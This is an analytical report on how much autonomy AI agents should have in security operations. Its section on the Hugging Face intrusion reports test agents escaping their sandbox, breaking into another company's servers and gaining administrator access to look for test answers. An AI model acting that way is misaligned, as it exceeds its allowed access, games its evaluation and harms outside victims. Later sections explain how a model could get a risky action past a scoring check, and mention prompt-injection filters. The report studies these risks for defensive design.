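ASD attached conditions to this encouragement. It asked for clear approval points for higher-risk activities, and for a way to review agents' actions and, where necessary, reverse them. It also advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses and to extend an agent's autonomy only as they gain confidence in the agent and improve their means of checking it.

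ASD's May guidance is more specific, but two of its rules are hard to reconcile. One requires human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". The other allows autonomous actions only if they are narrow in scope, preapproved and reversible. Isolating a laptop changes its state, so the first rule requires human approval. But isolation is also narrow and reversible, so under the second rule an agent could apparently do it alone if the action were preapproved.

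The two rules are compatible if a person can approve a type of action in advance instead of approving each instance. ASD's guidance on AI-enabled attacks supports this reading, since it recommends automated responses that meet those three conditions. On this reading, ASD's position is close to the case for acting within fixed limits. The Canadian, New Zealand and UK agencies later became co-authors of the May guidance, according to *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026), the page where NCSC-NZ released the joint version in August.

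ASD pays less attention to closing alerts. In its example SOC, the organisation gradually comes to trust an AI platform to suppress false positives, and the example includes no approval step. A consistent advise-only policy would treat suppressing an alert, like closing one, as an action that matters, or at least require people to check a sample of the suppressed alerts.

An organisation can support human approval today and still plan for much more autonomy later. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which also co-wrote the Five Eyes guidance, is planning a national defence system in which agents would help to detect and contain attackers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*.

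### Delay and routine approval

The main objection to models that only advise is that approval takes time. Gilbert + Tobin argues that a cyber defence loses its speed advantage once it needs a person's approval. John Hubbard, who teaches SOC courses, writes in the newsletter The Monday Brief that an effective defence must be at least as fast as the attacker, so the risks of automatic containment must be weighed against the consequences of responding slowly. In the Illinois attack, even if a model had detected the first scan, its request for permission to act might have gone unanswered until morning, as the alerts did.

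Organisations can shorten the delay without giving up approval. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, an alert from 30 November 2026, reports that attackers are using AI agents to make intrusions faster and more numerous. Among other measures, it advises organisations to designate people who may carry out preapproved, tested containment actions. An analyst with that authority doesn't have to find a manager first. Someone still has to be on duty, though, so a small organisation would have to pay for night cover or accept that some attacks will run until morning.

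The other half of the objection is that approval may become a formality. An analyst who has agreed with the last fifty proposals may not read the next one closely. ASD itself lists overreliance on AI and "oversight fatigue" among the risks. If analysts approve everything, approval delays the response without protecting the organisation, and an intruder who misleads the agent into proposing an action will get that action approved. How often this happens has to be judged from the evidence on human review. If it is common, the case for approval is much weaker, including the argument from privilege.

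The argument from speed applies only to actions that stop an attack in progress. Letting a model close alerts saves analysts work but doesn't stop an attack. Wiping a disk can usually wait once the machine is off the network, and deleting logs is almost never urgent. The need for speed also doesn't make an agent's error rate easier to measure or settle who is responsible when it disables the wrong account. An organisation could accept the argument in full, let its agent isolate laptops at night, and still require a person's approval before the agent wipes a disk or deletes a log.

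## The case for models that respond on their own

Some people in the security industry think AI should be free to contain attacks without asking, because a response that waits for approval usually comes too late. Curt Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, writes that it is time to "take AI off the leash" and let it deal with threats "without waiting for human approval at every step". Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* calls a tool that cannot operate at machine speed "unequivocally a liability". In BizTechReports' *Machine-Speed Cyber Warfare Forces Shift Beyond Human-in-the-Loop Security Models* (2026), Holocron Security argues that ranking alerts better won't close the gap with attackers as long as a person still has to approve the action. Aubley is chief executive of Sevii, which sells autonomous response, and the other two companies also sell security products.

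Supporters argue that attackers now spread through a network faster than people can review the activity. Analysts also have more alerts than they can read, so a request for approval may sit in a queue while the intruder takes over more of the network. A rule that requires approval prevents some wrongful actions, but the people who write such rules tend not to account for the damage done during the wait.

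### How quickly attackers spread

CrowdStrike, which sells endpoint security software, measures *breakout time*, which is how long an intruder takes to get from the first foothold to a second machine or to more powerful access. In criminal intrusions in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds, according to *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) by Marcus Hutchins, who writes as MalwareTech.

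The 29 minutes start when the intruder gets in, and the alert may come much later, so defenders can have far less time to respond. In the invented FIN-22 case, the intruder logged in to Ortiz's account at 01:51 and the endpoint alert came at 02:14. An intruder of average speed would reach a second machine at 02:20, six minutes after the alert. A model could probably finish its handful of searches and isolate the laptop in that time, but an analyst who has to wake up and log in would probably be too late.

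The average breakout time is limited as evidence because it covers only intrusions in which the attacker spread beyond the first machine. It excludes attacks that defenders stopped before that point, as well as espionage by states.

AI may have little to do with attackers' speed, but the cause makes little difference to a defender who has 29 minutes. CrowdStrike's average was already falling before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and MalwareTech sees little evidence that AI explains the later part of the decline. He also thinks few attackers use AI agents, though he wrote that in September 2026, before CISA's November alert about them.

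A language model may also be too slow to stop the fastest attacks. MalwareTech estimates that a leading model would need between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to triage attack data as long as his essay. That estimate is probably too high, because models read text much faster than they write it, and each call in Canale's simulation took only seconds. But an investigation takes several calls, with searches between them, so a 27-second breakout could easily be over before the investigation is.

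Another of Aubley's figures fits his argument badly. He writes, without naming a source, that attackers get a head start of 241 days on average. If intruders really go unnoticed for that long, an hour's wait for approval hardly matters, and the money should go into detection.

### More alerts than analysts can read

Uetz and colleagues recorded enough alerts from a single detection tool to keep over fifty analysts busy for a full shift every day, at ten minutes per alert. Aubley wants AI to investigate every detection so that analysts no longer do triage.

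This is a good argument for letting models investigate, but a much weaker one for letting them contain threats. Analysts would have to approve only the actions that the model proposes, and a model with good judgement wouldn't propose many. In Illinois, only about one alert in 10,000 came from a successful attack. A team that couldn't have read all the alerts could still have approved every containment, provided that someone was on duty overnight. If a model proposes more containments than analysts can review, most of the proposals are probably wrong, and the model isn't fit to act alone.

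Some of the overload is also self-inflicted. MalwareTech describes organisations that switch on every alert their products offer and send them all to the SOC, where the backlog gives an attacker plenty of time. Better tuning would help these organisations whether analysts or models have the authority to act.

In July 2026, a single attack spread over so many machines, with so many separate actions, that no person could follow it. This strengthens the workload argument.

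### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could attack software. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents running on these two models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, a replay of the agents' recorded actions.

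| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flags scanning by test agents; staff let the test continue |
| 9 July | First recorded action in the attack |
| 11 July, a Saturday | Agents first run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July | Agents have administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of linked servers) |
| 13 July | Last recorded action |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it |
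| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI starts the investigation that leads to its own agents a day later |

The replay contains 17,613 actions over about four and a half days. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of them took place on 11 July, an average of one every eleven seconds. The last action came after the security team had cut network access.

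According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model helped the company find the attack by separating real signals from the daily noise in its security data. Several such signals together revealed the intrusion. The disclosure gives no time for the first alert. But the agents spread through internal clusters over the weekend, and the company dates its detection and response to the following week, so the agents probably had most of two days before they were detected. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

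Models also helped to investigate the attack. Analysis agents went through the attack log in hours, a job that Hugging Face says would usually take days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. A SOC that relied on a hosted model for automatic containment might run into the same refusals during an attack.

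AI found the intrusion and reconstructed it, but people stopped it. A faster, automatic response would almost certainly have helped, though the case is weak evidence that requiring human approval is the problem. By OpenAI's account, the agents took just under 13 hours to get from one compromised server process to administrator-level access across several clusters. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* points out that some ransomware gangs need only hours without AI. If an analyst had seen a serious signal on Saturday evening and taken ten minutes to approve a containment action, those ten minutes would have made little difference. The harmful delay seems to have been the wait for anyone to look, and Hugging Face's remedy was to call a person sooner.

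The scale of the attack supports Aubley's side better. At one minute per action, a person would need almost 300 hours to read the whole log. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, so a responder who isolated the first one would have had to find the others while the agents kept moving. These agents were looking for test answers, and a criminal who directed similar agents at a company's backups might reach them faster.

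The intrusion is also evidence against one of MalwareTech's doubts. He cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, took over an undefended simulated company network in only three of ten attempts. In the intrusion, OpenAI's agents got administrator-level access to real production systems that had defenders.

The response to OpenAI's alert on 27 June was a different kind of failure, because the responders were quick enough but didn't grasp what the agents were doing. They traced the scanning to an authorised security test and advised that the test need not stop. An autonomous agent with the same facts might well have closed the alert, since an authorised test is a textbook benign trigger. Stopping that run might not have prevented the July intrusion, because the agents later got out through a different flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident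 and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that safeguards must "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". Such speed would have helped in July, but in June it would have helped only if the safeguard had also judged the activity better than the staff did.

### Products that contain attacks automatically

In July 2026, the security company Blackpoint Cyber released an agent that independently contains attacks on user accounts. It works in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace and acts only on identity threats it detects with high confidence, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). An identity threat is a sign that someone other than its owner is using an account, such as the foreign login to Ortiz's account. Containing one usually means ending the account's sessions or blocking new logins.

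Accounts are a sensible place to start because staff can restore access quickly, and minutes matter when an intruder with a working password can read mail and files at once. Much then depends on what "high confidence" means, since a confidence score is useful only if it matches how often the agent is right. Of the accounts it scores at 95%, about 95 in 100 should turn out to be compromised. At that rate, an agent that blocks 20 accounts a month would wrongly lock out about one person, which many organisations would accept. If the agent is overconfident and only 70 in 100 are compromised, it would wrongly lock out about six.

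Aubley writes that Sevii's customers set rules for what the agent may do to each class of asset, such as workstations, production servers or critical infrastructure. The software fixes problems on low-risk assets automatically, but people review and approve the isolation, restarting or patching of high-value systems. Despite the talk of leashes, this is close to a policy of acting within fixed limits. Taken literally, Holocron's argument would mean removing the approvals that Aubley keeps.

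A cautious buyer would want to limit an agent by both its confidence and the class of asset it may act on, because the two limits guard against different mistakes. An agent with a high confidence threshold can still disable a payroll clerk's account on payday, and restricting it to ordinary laptops doesn't prevent it from isolating hundreds of them on a bad verdict.

### When the verdict is wrong

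A faster response helps only when the verdict is right. MalwareTech accepts that a faster SOC would stop more attackers "so long as accuracy is maintained", but he considers many products that rely on AI alone unreliable. In *Why We Can’t Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense*, Steve Durbin (2026) warns against confusing automation with safety.

Speed doesn't help if an agent mistakes an attack for harmless activity, because the agent closes the alert and the intruder carries on. The opposite mistake can quickly affect many machines. Suppose that IT really had installed the "UpdateCheck" task on all 212 laptops in the FIN-22 example. An agent that mistook the task for an attack could isolate every laptop before the help desk had answered the first call.

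Supporters of automatic containment reply that missing an attack is worse than isolating a machine by mistake. Aubley concedes that outcomes "won't always be perfect". MalwareTech, who opposes most of what these vendors sell, also makes this argument, saying that staff can always reconnect a machine or unlock an account, but "you can't un-ransom a network". He asks what work any one employee could do in those few minutes that would justify the risk of staying online. It is hard to think of any for an ordinary laptop at two in the morning. For a server that takes payments, the outage may be the larger loss, and whether automatic containment is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is wrong.

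His version doesn't need a language model, though. Some alerts, such as those for software that steals stored passwords, are rarely false, and nearly every EDR product can isolate the machine as soon as one fires. This requires no reasoning and is faster than any model could be. Better still, he argues, organisations can keep passwords where an intruder can't reach them and stop ordinary machines from connecting to each other, so that less depends on responding quickly.

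The model is left with the cases that a fixed rule can't settle. The foreign login to Ortiz's account could be an intruder or a clerk on holiday, and somebody has to investigate to find out. An investigation adds most in such cases, but its verdict is also most likely to be wrong there. The clearest attacks, where acting at once is easiest to justify, mostly don't need a model. Aubley answers that response playbooks take months to write and are probably out of date by the time they work. That is a fair criticism of elaborate SOAR scripts, but it hardly applies to a rule that isolates a laptop when one reliable alert fires.

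An agent with the authority to act can respond without waiting for approval, which tools that only speed up triage can't do. In many organisations, the SOC needs other departments to agree before it can order a response. MalwareTech notes that if this takes 30 minutes, an attacker of average speed gets away even when triage is instant. Isolating a machine may not be enough, because an intruder with a stolen password can come back through another machine. Organisations often put off changing such passwords for fear of breaking the services that use them. An agent could isolate the machine and change the password within a minute, but it would need authority over the accounts that run business systems, and a wrong verdict could stop a system for everyone who uses it.

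## The case for models that act within fixed limits

In a middle course between only advising and responding freely, the model proposes an action and a deterministic policy (fixed rules in ordinary code) determines whether it is carried out. Under such a policy, an agent could isolate a clerk's laptop at two in the morning without human approval, but would need a person's approval to isolate a payment server.

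The best argument for fixed limits is that they contain the damage even if nobody knows how often the model is wrong. If the agent may isolate at most five ordinary laptops an hour, then at worst five people lose the use of their laptops in that hour, whether the model makes a mistake or an attacker is influencing it. People can also read the policy in advance, like a SOAR script, and it stays the same when the vendor replaces the model. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, describes a language model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output other software must validate before executing it.

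Supporters of the other two views already accept some limits of this kind, as ASD's guidance and Sevii's product show. The disagreement is mostly about how much to rely on them.

### Blocking an address, from proposal to rollback

Two systems together cover every stage of an action. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model's output becomes a command. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to execute a block safely and undo it.

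Suppose that a model investigating the invented FIN-22 alert wants to block 203.0.113.40, the server from which the laptop downloaded its file.

1. The model outputs the name of an action, "block IP", and the address. It doesn't write the command. Koutidis's system accepts six named actions; the other five kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user or run a script from a prepared template.
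2. The management server checks that the action is on the list and that the argument has the form of an IP address. The address alone passes. The same address with a second command attached to it fails.
3. The server inserts the address into a prepared command for the machine's operating system. The address is the only part of the command that came from the model.
4. Software checks that the command uses a permitted program and contains no characters that could start another command. A cap on actions per cycle, and a waiting period before the same rule can act on the same target again, keep a burst of alerts from causing a burst of blocks.
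5. Huynh's system compares the address with a list of protected addresses when the alert arrives, and again just before execution in case somebody has added it in the meantime.
6. The level of risk determines what happens next. A high-risk alert may lead straight to a block if the current policy allows it. A medium-risk alert waits for an administrator, and a low-risk one goes on a watchlist, where repeated activity can raise its level.
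7. The response software adds a firewall rule with a time limit. The block ends when the time runs out, or sooner if someone rolls it back.

A software crash during the last step can leave it unclear whether the firewall rule exists. On restart, Huynh's system checks for the rule and, if it finds it, marks the job as finished. If the check is inconclusive, the system leaves the incident for a person. It never repeats the action automatically, because that could create a duplicate rule.

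A mistaken block can interrupt many people before anyone rolls it back, because, as Huynh and colleagues warn, users can share one address.

Joining the two systems gives the model more influence than Huynh and colleagues would allow. In their design, fixed rules choose the severity and the playbook before the model runs, and the model only writes advice. They ran 96 functional tests and measurements on one computer, using simulated alerts, and all gave the expected results. Twelve covered the lifecycle of a firewall rule, and two further tests covered crashes. The tests are good evidence that the software follows its rules, but they don't measure how often those rules would block the wrong address.

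### Tests of named actions

Koutidis and colleagues tested their system with phi4:14b, a fairly small model that they ran on their own machine. Their larger test covered a filter that screens what the model reads. The system with the filter caught 189 of 200 hostile inputs, compared with 50 for the model alone, and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 ordinary log lines.

A smaller live test bears on the limits themselves. The researchers injected 54 alerts from three staged attacks, and the model proposed 41 actions:

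- During a password-guessing attack, it proposed 36 address blocks, all against the right address.
- When an intruder opened a remote command line, it proposed killing a process but took the target from the wrong field of the alert. The researchers report that the argument check would have rejected this target because it didn't have the required form.
- When an intruder used a valid account, it never proposed disabling the account. It proposed four address blocks instead.

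The paper counts the last case as a contained failure because blocking an address is a permitted action. The mistake would do little damage, but an intruder with a working password could return from another address.

None of the 41 actions ran, because the researchers had set the system to require manual approval. The test therefore shows what the model proposes but leaves the command templates and rate limits largely untested. The researchers recommend human approval or a delay, partly because the filter raised the median time per call from 0.3 to 14 seconds. The actions on the list also need to be chosen carefully, since even a short list of named actions can include unsafe ones. This list includes deleting a file, which may be impossible to undo.

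In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) let the blocks take effect on an emulated company network during a staged attack. Each agent comes with a file that lists the actions it may request and the fields its report must contain. Software rejects any report that doesn't conform.

In 13 of 18 trials, the agent produced a valid block 26 to 76 seconds after its first prompt, and the block confined the attack to the first machine. In four others, the software rejected the model's final answer because it lacked the required report, and the attacker went on to infect seven machines and steal four files. In one of these four, the model had written eight reports earlier but left the report out of its final answer.

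Strict checks therefore have a drawback when an attack is real. The researchers reply that a formatting failure is easy to identify and can be easily repaired by changing the prompt or the software that reads the report. Using a better model may also be enough. GPT-5.2 contained the attack in all six of its trials, Claude 3.5 Haiku in five and GPT-4o mini in only two. Apart from some monitoring, the network carried no ordinary business traffic, so the trials don't show how often the models would block legitimate traffic.

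### Checking a whole response plan

Some mistakes show up only when software checks several actions together. Restoring a machine after an attack is reasonable, for example, but doing it before anyone has collected evidence can destroy the record of what happened. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the model's whole plan before an analyst reviews it or anyone executes it.

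The checker has four rules. One requires isolating a machine when the logs show a particular way of opening a remote command line, and another requires collecting evidence before restoring a machine. The other two require approval for isolating a machine and for restoring one. The checker inserts missing steps and removes actions that lack approval.

The researchers took 200 closed incidents from a financial-sector SOC and had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write plans for each, once with the policy in the prompt and once without. Of the 800 plans, this share broke at least one rule before the checker corrected them:

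| Model | Policy left out of the prompt | Policy in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |

The Claude result is strong evidence for making the decision in code. The model was given the rules and broke them more than twice as often. The checker applied them the same way every time and removed 466 actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations).

The rest of the evidence is weaker. The rules on order and required steps are the main reason to check a whole plan, but they had no effect on the results because only the two approval rules applied to these incidents. Barbieri and colleagues also report that the checker never removed a step that the analysts had taken. But the data did not include the SOC's approval logs, and the evidence of approval came from the analysts' recorded tasks. The checker therefore apparently relied on records of which isolations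 people had accepted, which would not be available during a live incident.

In live use, sending an unapproved isolation to an analyst would probably be better than deleting it from the plan, because the analyst might want to approve it. The checker has a setting for this, which keeps useful proposals but gives analysts more unnecessary ones to read.

### Rollback and simulated testing

Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, propose three further limits. Their agent may take only reversible actions on its own, must attach a script that undoes each action, and must first try the action on a simulated copy of the network. The simulation should catch mistakes such as isolating the only DNS server, which would cut off far more than one machine.

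The paper describes these three safeguards but measures only detection and speed. The system reached a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.87 on eight days of logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory that were not used in training. The median time from the first suspicious event to a written recommendation was 6.3 seconds over 100 runs. A separately trained program, not the language model, chooses among four kinds of lookup and a final verdict, none of which stops an attack from spreading. The language model, which has 8 billion parameters, writes the explanation for the analyst.

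Vallabhaneni and colleagues also contradict themselves about approval. They require a person to approve any change to infrastructure, but elsewhere they let reversible containment run automatically after a second model has checked the reasoning. They class disconnecting a machine as irreversible, whereas MalwareTech defends automatic isolation by arguing that staff can always reconnect the machine. The effect of a rule that permits only reversible actions therefore depends on who decides which actions are reversible.

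The best measurements of such safeguards come from a neighbouring field, the repair of failing online services. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, injected five kinds of fault into a test application and ran 100 trials of each. They used a model of roughly GPT-4's ability and compared three ways of carrying out its repairs:

| | Trials repaired | Healthy services harmed | Rollbacks that worked | Actions sent to a person |
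|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's repair runs directly | 64% | 25.6% | 55% | 0% |
| The model may choose only from five named actions | 78% | 14.2% | 70% | 0% |
| Named actions, plus simulation and a rollback check | 87.4% | 5.2% | 90% | 35% |

Restricting the model to named actions reduced the harm by almost half and increased the number of faults repaired. Adding simulation and the rollback check reduced the harm further, but people also reviewed about a third of the actions in that version, so the further reduction wasn't due to software alone. One rollback in ten still failed. Teams that rely on rollbacks should rehearse them, especially if a model wrote the scripts.

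The rollback check also shows how a fixed rule can have a gap. It gives each action a score:

score = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

B is the action's blast radius in the simulation, which is the number of services that slow down or fail, weighted toward busy services and longer disruptions. Bmax is the largest blast radius among the actions the model has proposed for the incident. r runs from 0 to 1 according to how easily staff can undo that type of action, and is 0.1 for restarting a service. Actions that score at least 0.6 run automatically.

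If the restart is the only proposal, B equals Bmax, so the score is 0.1 and a person reviews it. If the model also proposes an action three times as disruptive, the restart's score rises to 1 − (1/3) × 0.9 = 0.7 and it runs automatically, although it is no safer than before. A model could therefore get a risky action past the check by listing a worse one beside it. A fixed ceiling on B, like the 5G system's cap on the customer traffic that an action may put at risk, would prevent this.

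Researchers have also tested simulation in security. In *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, Gao, Li and Hammar (2026) built a working replica of a five-server network and had a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model try its recovery commands there. If a command failed in the replica, the system dropped it from the plan. Over 50 runs of each of three attacks, the system recovered the network about 90% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for two earlier methods.

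However, the researchers also ran the evaluation in the replica. They tested the commands on the same network they were trying to save, so the result can't show what happens when a replica is out of date or incomplete. In a large company it would usually be both. Building a replica also takes time a defender may not have, and the reported recovery times leave out planning and testing.

### Adding steps to a fixed playbook

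A model can also be allowed to add steps to a response but not remove any. In *CyberLLM*, Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues (2026) designed such a system for cars, where a wrong action could endanger people. A fixed playbook supplies the core steps for each kind of problem. The model may propose extra steps, and it is prompted to prefer those that gather evidence or confirm that a fix worked.

A guard then checks every step, whatever its source. Fixed rules require that the task is allowed, the action suits the task, all the information behind the action came from authenticated sources, and the action writes only to trusted destinations. A separate model also assesses whether the action serves the task. It can block a step but can't approve one that fails the fixed rules.

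With this arrangement, a mistaken or manipulated model can't drop a core step from the playbook. But when the guard blocks a step, the system raises its response level and plans again. A plan that was too risky can therefore lead to a more forceful one, which the guard also has to catch.

The published test covers the detection half of the system but not the guarded response. The researchers planted 47 flaws in nine pieces of vehicle software. Fixed rules found 16 of them, and adding GPT-4o raised the total to about 33, with no false alarms on two clean files. The paper states that the system never takes an unsafe action without approval, but this describes the design and wasn't tested.

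### Mistakes that pass every check

A policy on actions has nothing to check when the model decides that no action is needed. In the one PocketAgents trial that ended in neither a block nor a rejection, the model submitted a valid report that it had not confirmed any malware. The software accepted the report, and the attack ran to completion. Wrongly closing an alert is the same kind of mistake, and a SOC offers far more opportunities to make it. Designers can best address this by treating closing an alert as an action that needs permission. Canale does this with a fixed policy on which alerts the model may close, though the model still decides whether to close each of those alerts.

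A permitted action can also hit the wrong target. In Koutidis's live test, the argument check could catch the misdirected kill command only because the target had the wrong form. If the command had given the number of another running process, it would have passed. Barbieri and colleagues propose also checking that the target appears in the logs the agent has read. They applied this check only after the trials, and all 13 blocks passed. In live use, it would stop the agent from blocking an address the model had invented, but not a harmless address that appears in the same logs as the attacker's. Simulation has a similar weakness. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that an action aimed at the wrong service can still run if it looks harmless in the simulation.

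Designers can't rule out such errors, so they try to limit how much each one affects and how long it lasts. A protected list prevents the model from acting on the most important systems, and a time limit removes a mistaken block even if nobody notices it. These limits are reasonable for a laptop or an outside address, but they are less reassuring for a busy server, where even a ten-minute block may be enough to cause damage.

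Individually harmless steps can also cause harm together. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) gives the example of an agent that gradually weakens a system's configuration through a series of permitted changes. A rate cap prevents an agent from isolating all 212 laptops in the FIN-22 example one after another, but not from adding one narrow exclusion to a detection rule every week. Catching that requires a policy based on the history of actions, and the paper concedes that judging such patterns may take statistical methods, which bring back some of the uncertainty that fixed rules were supposed to remove.

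Rules also go out of date, and some are missing from the start. SOCpilot gained its rule on approval for isolating a machine after an audit of the incidents showed that it was missing. It still had no rule on blocking outgoing addresses when the test ran, and the models proposed 90 such blocks that the analysts had not made. Huynh and colleagues warn that their hand-maintained categories don't automatically cover new kinds of alert.

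The usual safeguard is to deny by default, so that the agent can't take an action nobody has listed. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* recommends this, and also recommends that the agent lose the power to make changes if the policy software fails. Denying by default works well for new kinds of action but can leave new machines unprotected. If the limits rely on a list of protected machines, a payment server that went live last week may not be on it yet, and the agent could isolate that server. It is safer to list the machines that the agent may isolate, because a new server is then off limits until somebody adds it. The drawback is that the agent has to wait for a person when an unlisted machine is attacked.

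If code makes the final decision, a model may not be needed for familiar alerts. Huynh and colleagues compared fixed rules alone with a version that added a very small model, qwen2.5:1.5b, to write the analysis. The rules alone met every automatic criterion in all 30 runs. The version with the model did so in 18 of 30 and took about 38 seconds longer. This supports MalwareTech's view that a simple rule should handle the clearest cases, though a much larger model would probably have done better.

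A model is more useful when the right target depends on context. In one PocketAgents trial, a single address hosted both a legitimate monitoring service and the attacker's control server, on different ports. A fixed rule about that address would have cut off the monitoring or missed the attacker. GPT-5.2 compared the programs behind the two connections and identified the malicious one, and the software let it block that connection. But the software's fixed checks covered only the form of the report and the type of action, so they would also have let the model block the monitoring service by mistake.

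## How many attacks models miss in triage

A model allowed to close alerts can dismiss a real attack without exceeding its permissions, so its miss rate matters even if it has little other authority. In recent tests, models missed anywhere from almost none of the attacks to nearly all of them. The models differed in quality, and the tests also differed, especially in how much evidence the model could examine and how varied the attacks were.

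### Five agents on the same alerts

The most detailed test is ALERT-BENCH, which Tsegai and colleagues published in October 2026. It replays four days of logs from a public dataset, including a staged attack, through a working SIEM. An agent starts with only one alert and has to search the SIEM for evidence, then close or escalate the alert.

The sample has 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. Of those, 126 came from a program guessing addresses on a web server and 94 from a scan for flaws in WordPress, a common website system. Three came from a scan for other services, and two from the attacker gaining administrator rights. The 1,022 harmless alerts were mostly successful email logins and routine network notices.

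Every agent ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that is now well out of date. The agents differed in how they organised the work. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Agent | How it works | Attack alerts closed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass | Makes up to three searches and decides | 91 | 1 |
| Step-by-step | Makes up to five searches, choosing each after reading the last result | 116 | 15 |
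| Majority-vote | Runs the step-by-step investigation three times and takes the majority verdict | 122 | 3 |
| Self-review | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 | 65 |
| Self-questioning | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its verdict | 158 | 69 |

Even the best agent closed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst closed 70.2%. Extra computation didn't help. The self-questioning agent used more than 33,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per alert, compared with about 5,000 for the one-pass agent.

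The agents didn't all miss the same alerts, though. All five closed 26 of the attack alerts, while at least one agent escalated each of the other 199. A SOC that ran all five and escalated whatever any of them flagged would catch 88% of the attack alerts, but it would also escalate 143 harmless ones. GPT-4.1 could evidently recognise most of the attack alerts, but whether it did depended on how the agent gathered and reviewed the evidence.

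### Why the agents closed real attacks

Tsegai and colleagues analysed the transcripts of all 6,235 investigations and found three recurring problems.

The step-by-step agent closed 69 of 70 attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, but 47 of 155 when at least one search returned something. An empty result shows only that a particular search found nothing, and the agent may have searched for the wrong name or hour. In the invented FIN-22 case, the model checked that the other laptops were sending logs before it drew any conclusion from the lack of records from them. None of these five agents was required to make this kind of check.

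Closing an alert without retrieving any records is easy to overlook as a problem because it's usually the right call. The five agents did this in 1,148 investigations, and 937 of those closures were correct. The other 211 were attack alerts, more than a third of all the attacks the agents missed. Some of these alerts may have been harder to judge anyway, so better searches wouldn't necessarily have caught them all.

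Agents made more mistakes overall when asked to review their own work. The self-review agent changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 mistakes and introducing 79. The self-questioning agent corrected 25 and introduced 132. The self-review agent mostly turned correct closures into false alarms, while the self-questioning agent dismissed real attacks it had already detected. In 74 of its 95 changes, the self-review agent had retrieved no new records and was rereading the same evidence with its earlier reasoning still in its context.

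The agents also did no more work before closing an alert than before escalating it, and four of the five retrieved fewer records. This is partly the empty-search problem again, since an agent that finds nothing tends to close the alert. But it also means that none of the designs required stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, even though nobody may look at a closed alert again.

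### AIDA

Tsegai and colleagues then built an agent to address these problems. AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) divides the work among four roles:

1. The *Strategist*, a language model, requests up to five searches. It then has to commit to a verdict and cite the evidence for it.
2. The *Executor*, ordinary software with no model in it, runs the searches. It records separately whether each one returned records, found nothing or failed, and no role can overwrite an entry.
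3. The *Adversary*, a separate call to the model, gets the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence against the verdict, or for missing evidence that could change it.
4. The *Judge*, another separate call, either makes the final decision or names what is missing and orders another round, up to a maximum of three. To escalate, it needs concrete evidence of an attack. To close, it needs evidence of a harmless explanation or a search thorough enough to justify stopping.

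In one example, the Strategist recommended, with 95% confidence, escalating an alert about seven email logins to one account within three minutes. The Adversary pointed out that there had been no failed logins and no outside connections, which fits a mail program reconnecting. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA closed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, a miss rate of 3.1%, while the one-pass agent closed 91. AIDA escalated 230 alerts (18.4% of the total), of which 218 belonged to the attack and 12 were harmless. Among the 1,017 alerts it closed, about one in 145 was part of the attack. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

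AIDA escalated 18.4% of the alerts in a sample where 18% were attack alerts, and nearly all of those escalations were right. If it kept the same error rates in a real queue with one attack alert in 10,000, as in Illinois, fewer than one escalation in a hundred would be right. Out of a million alerts, analysts would receive 97 attack alerts and about 11,700 harmless ones.

The four-role structure is also probably not what reduced the misses. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, and each time it stopped a harmless alert from going to an analyst. It never rescued an attack that the Strategist wanted to close. All 218 detections were therefore already in the Strategist's verdicts. A smaller experiment, on 300 of the alerts, points the same way:

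| Roles in use (besides the Executor) | Attack alerts closed (of 54) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
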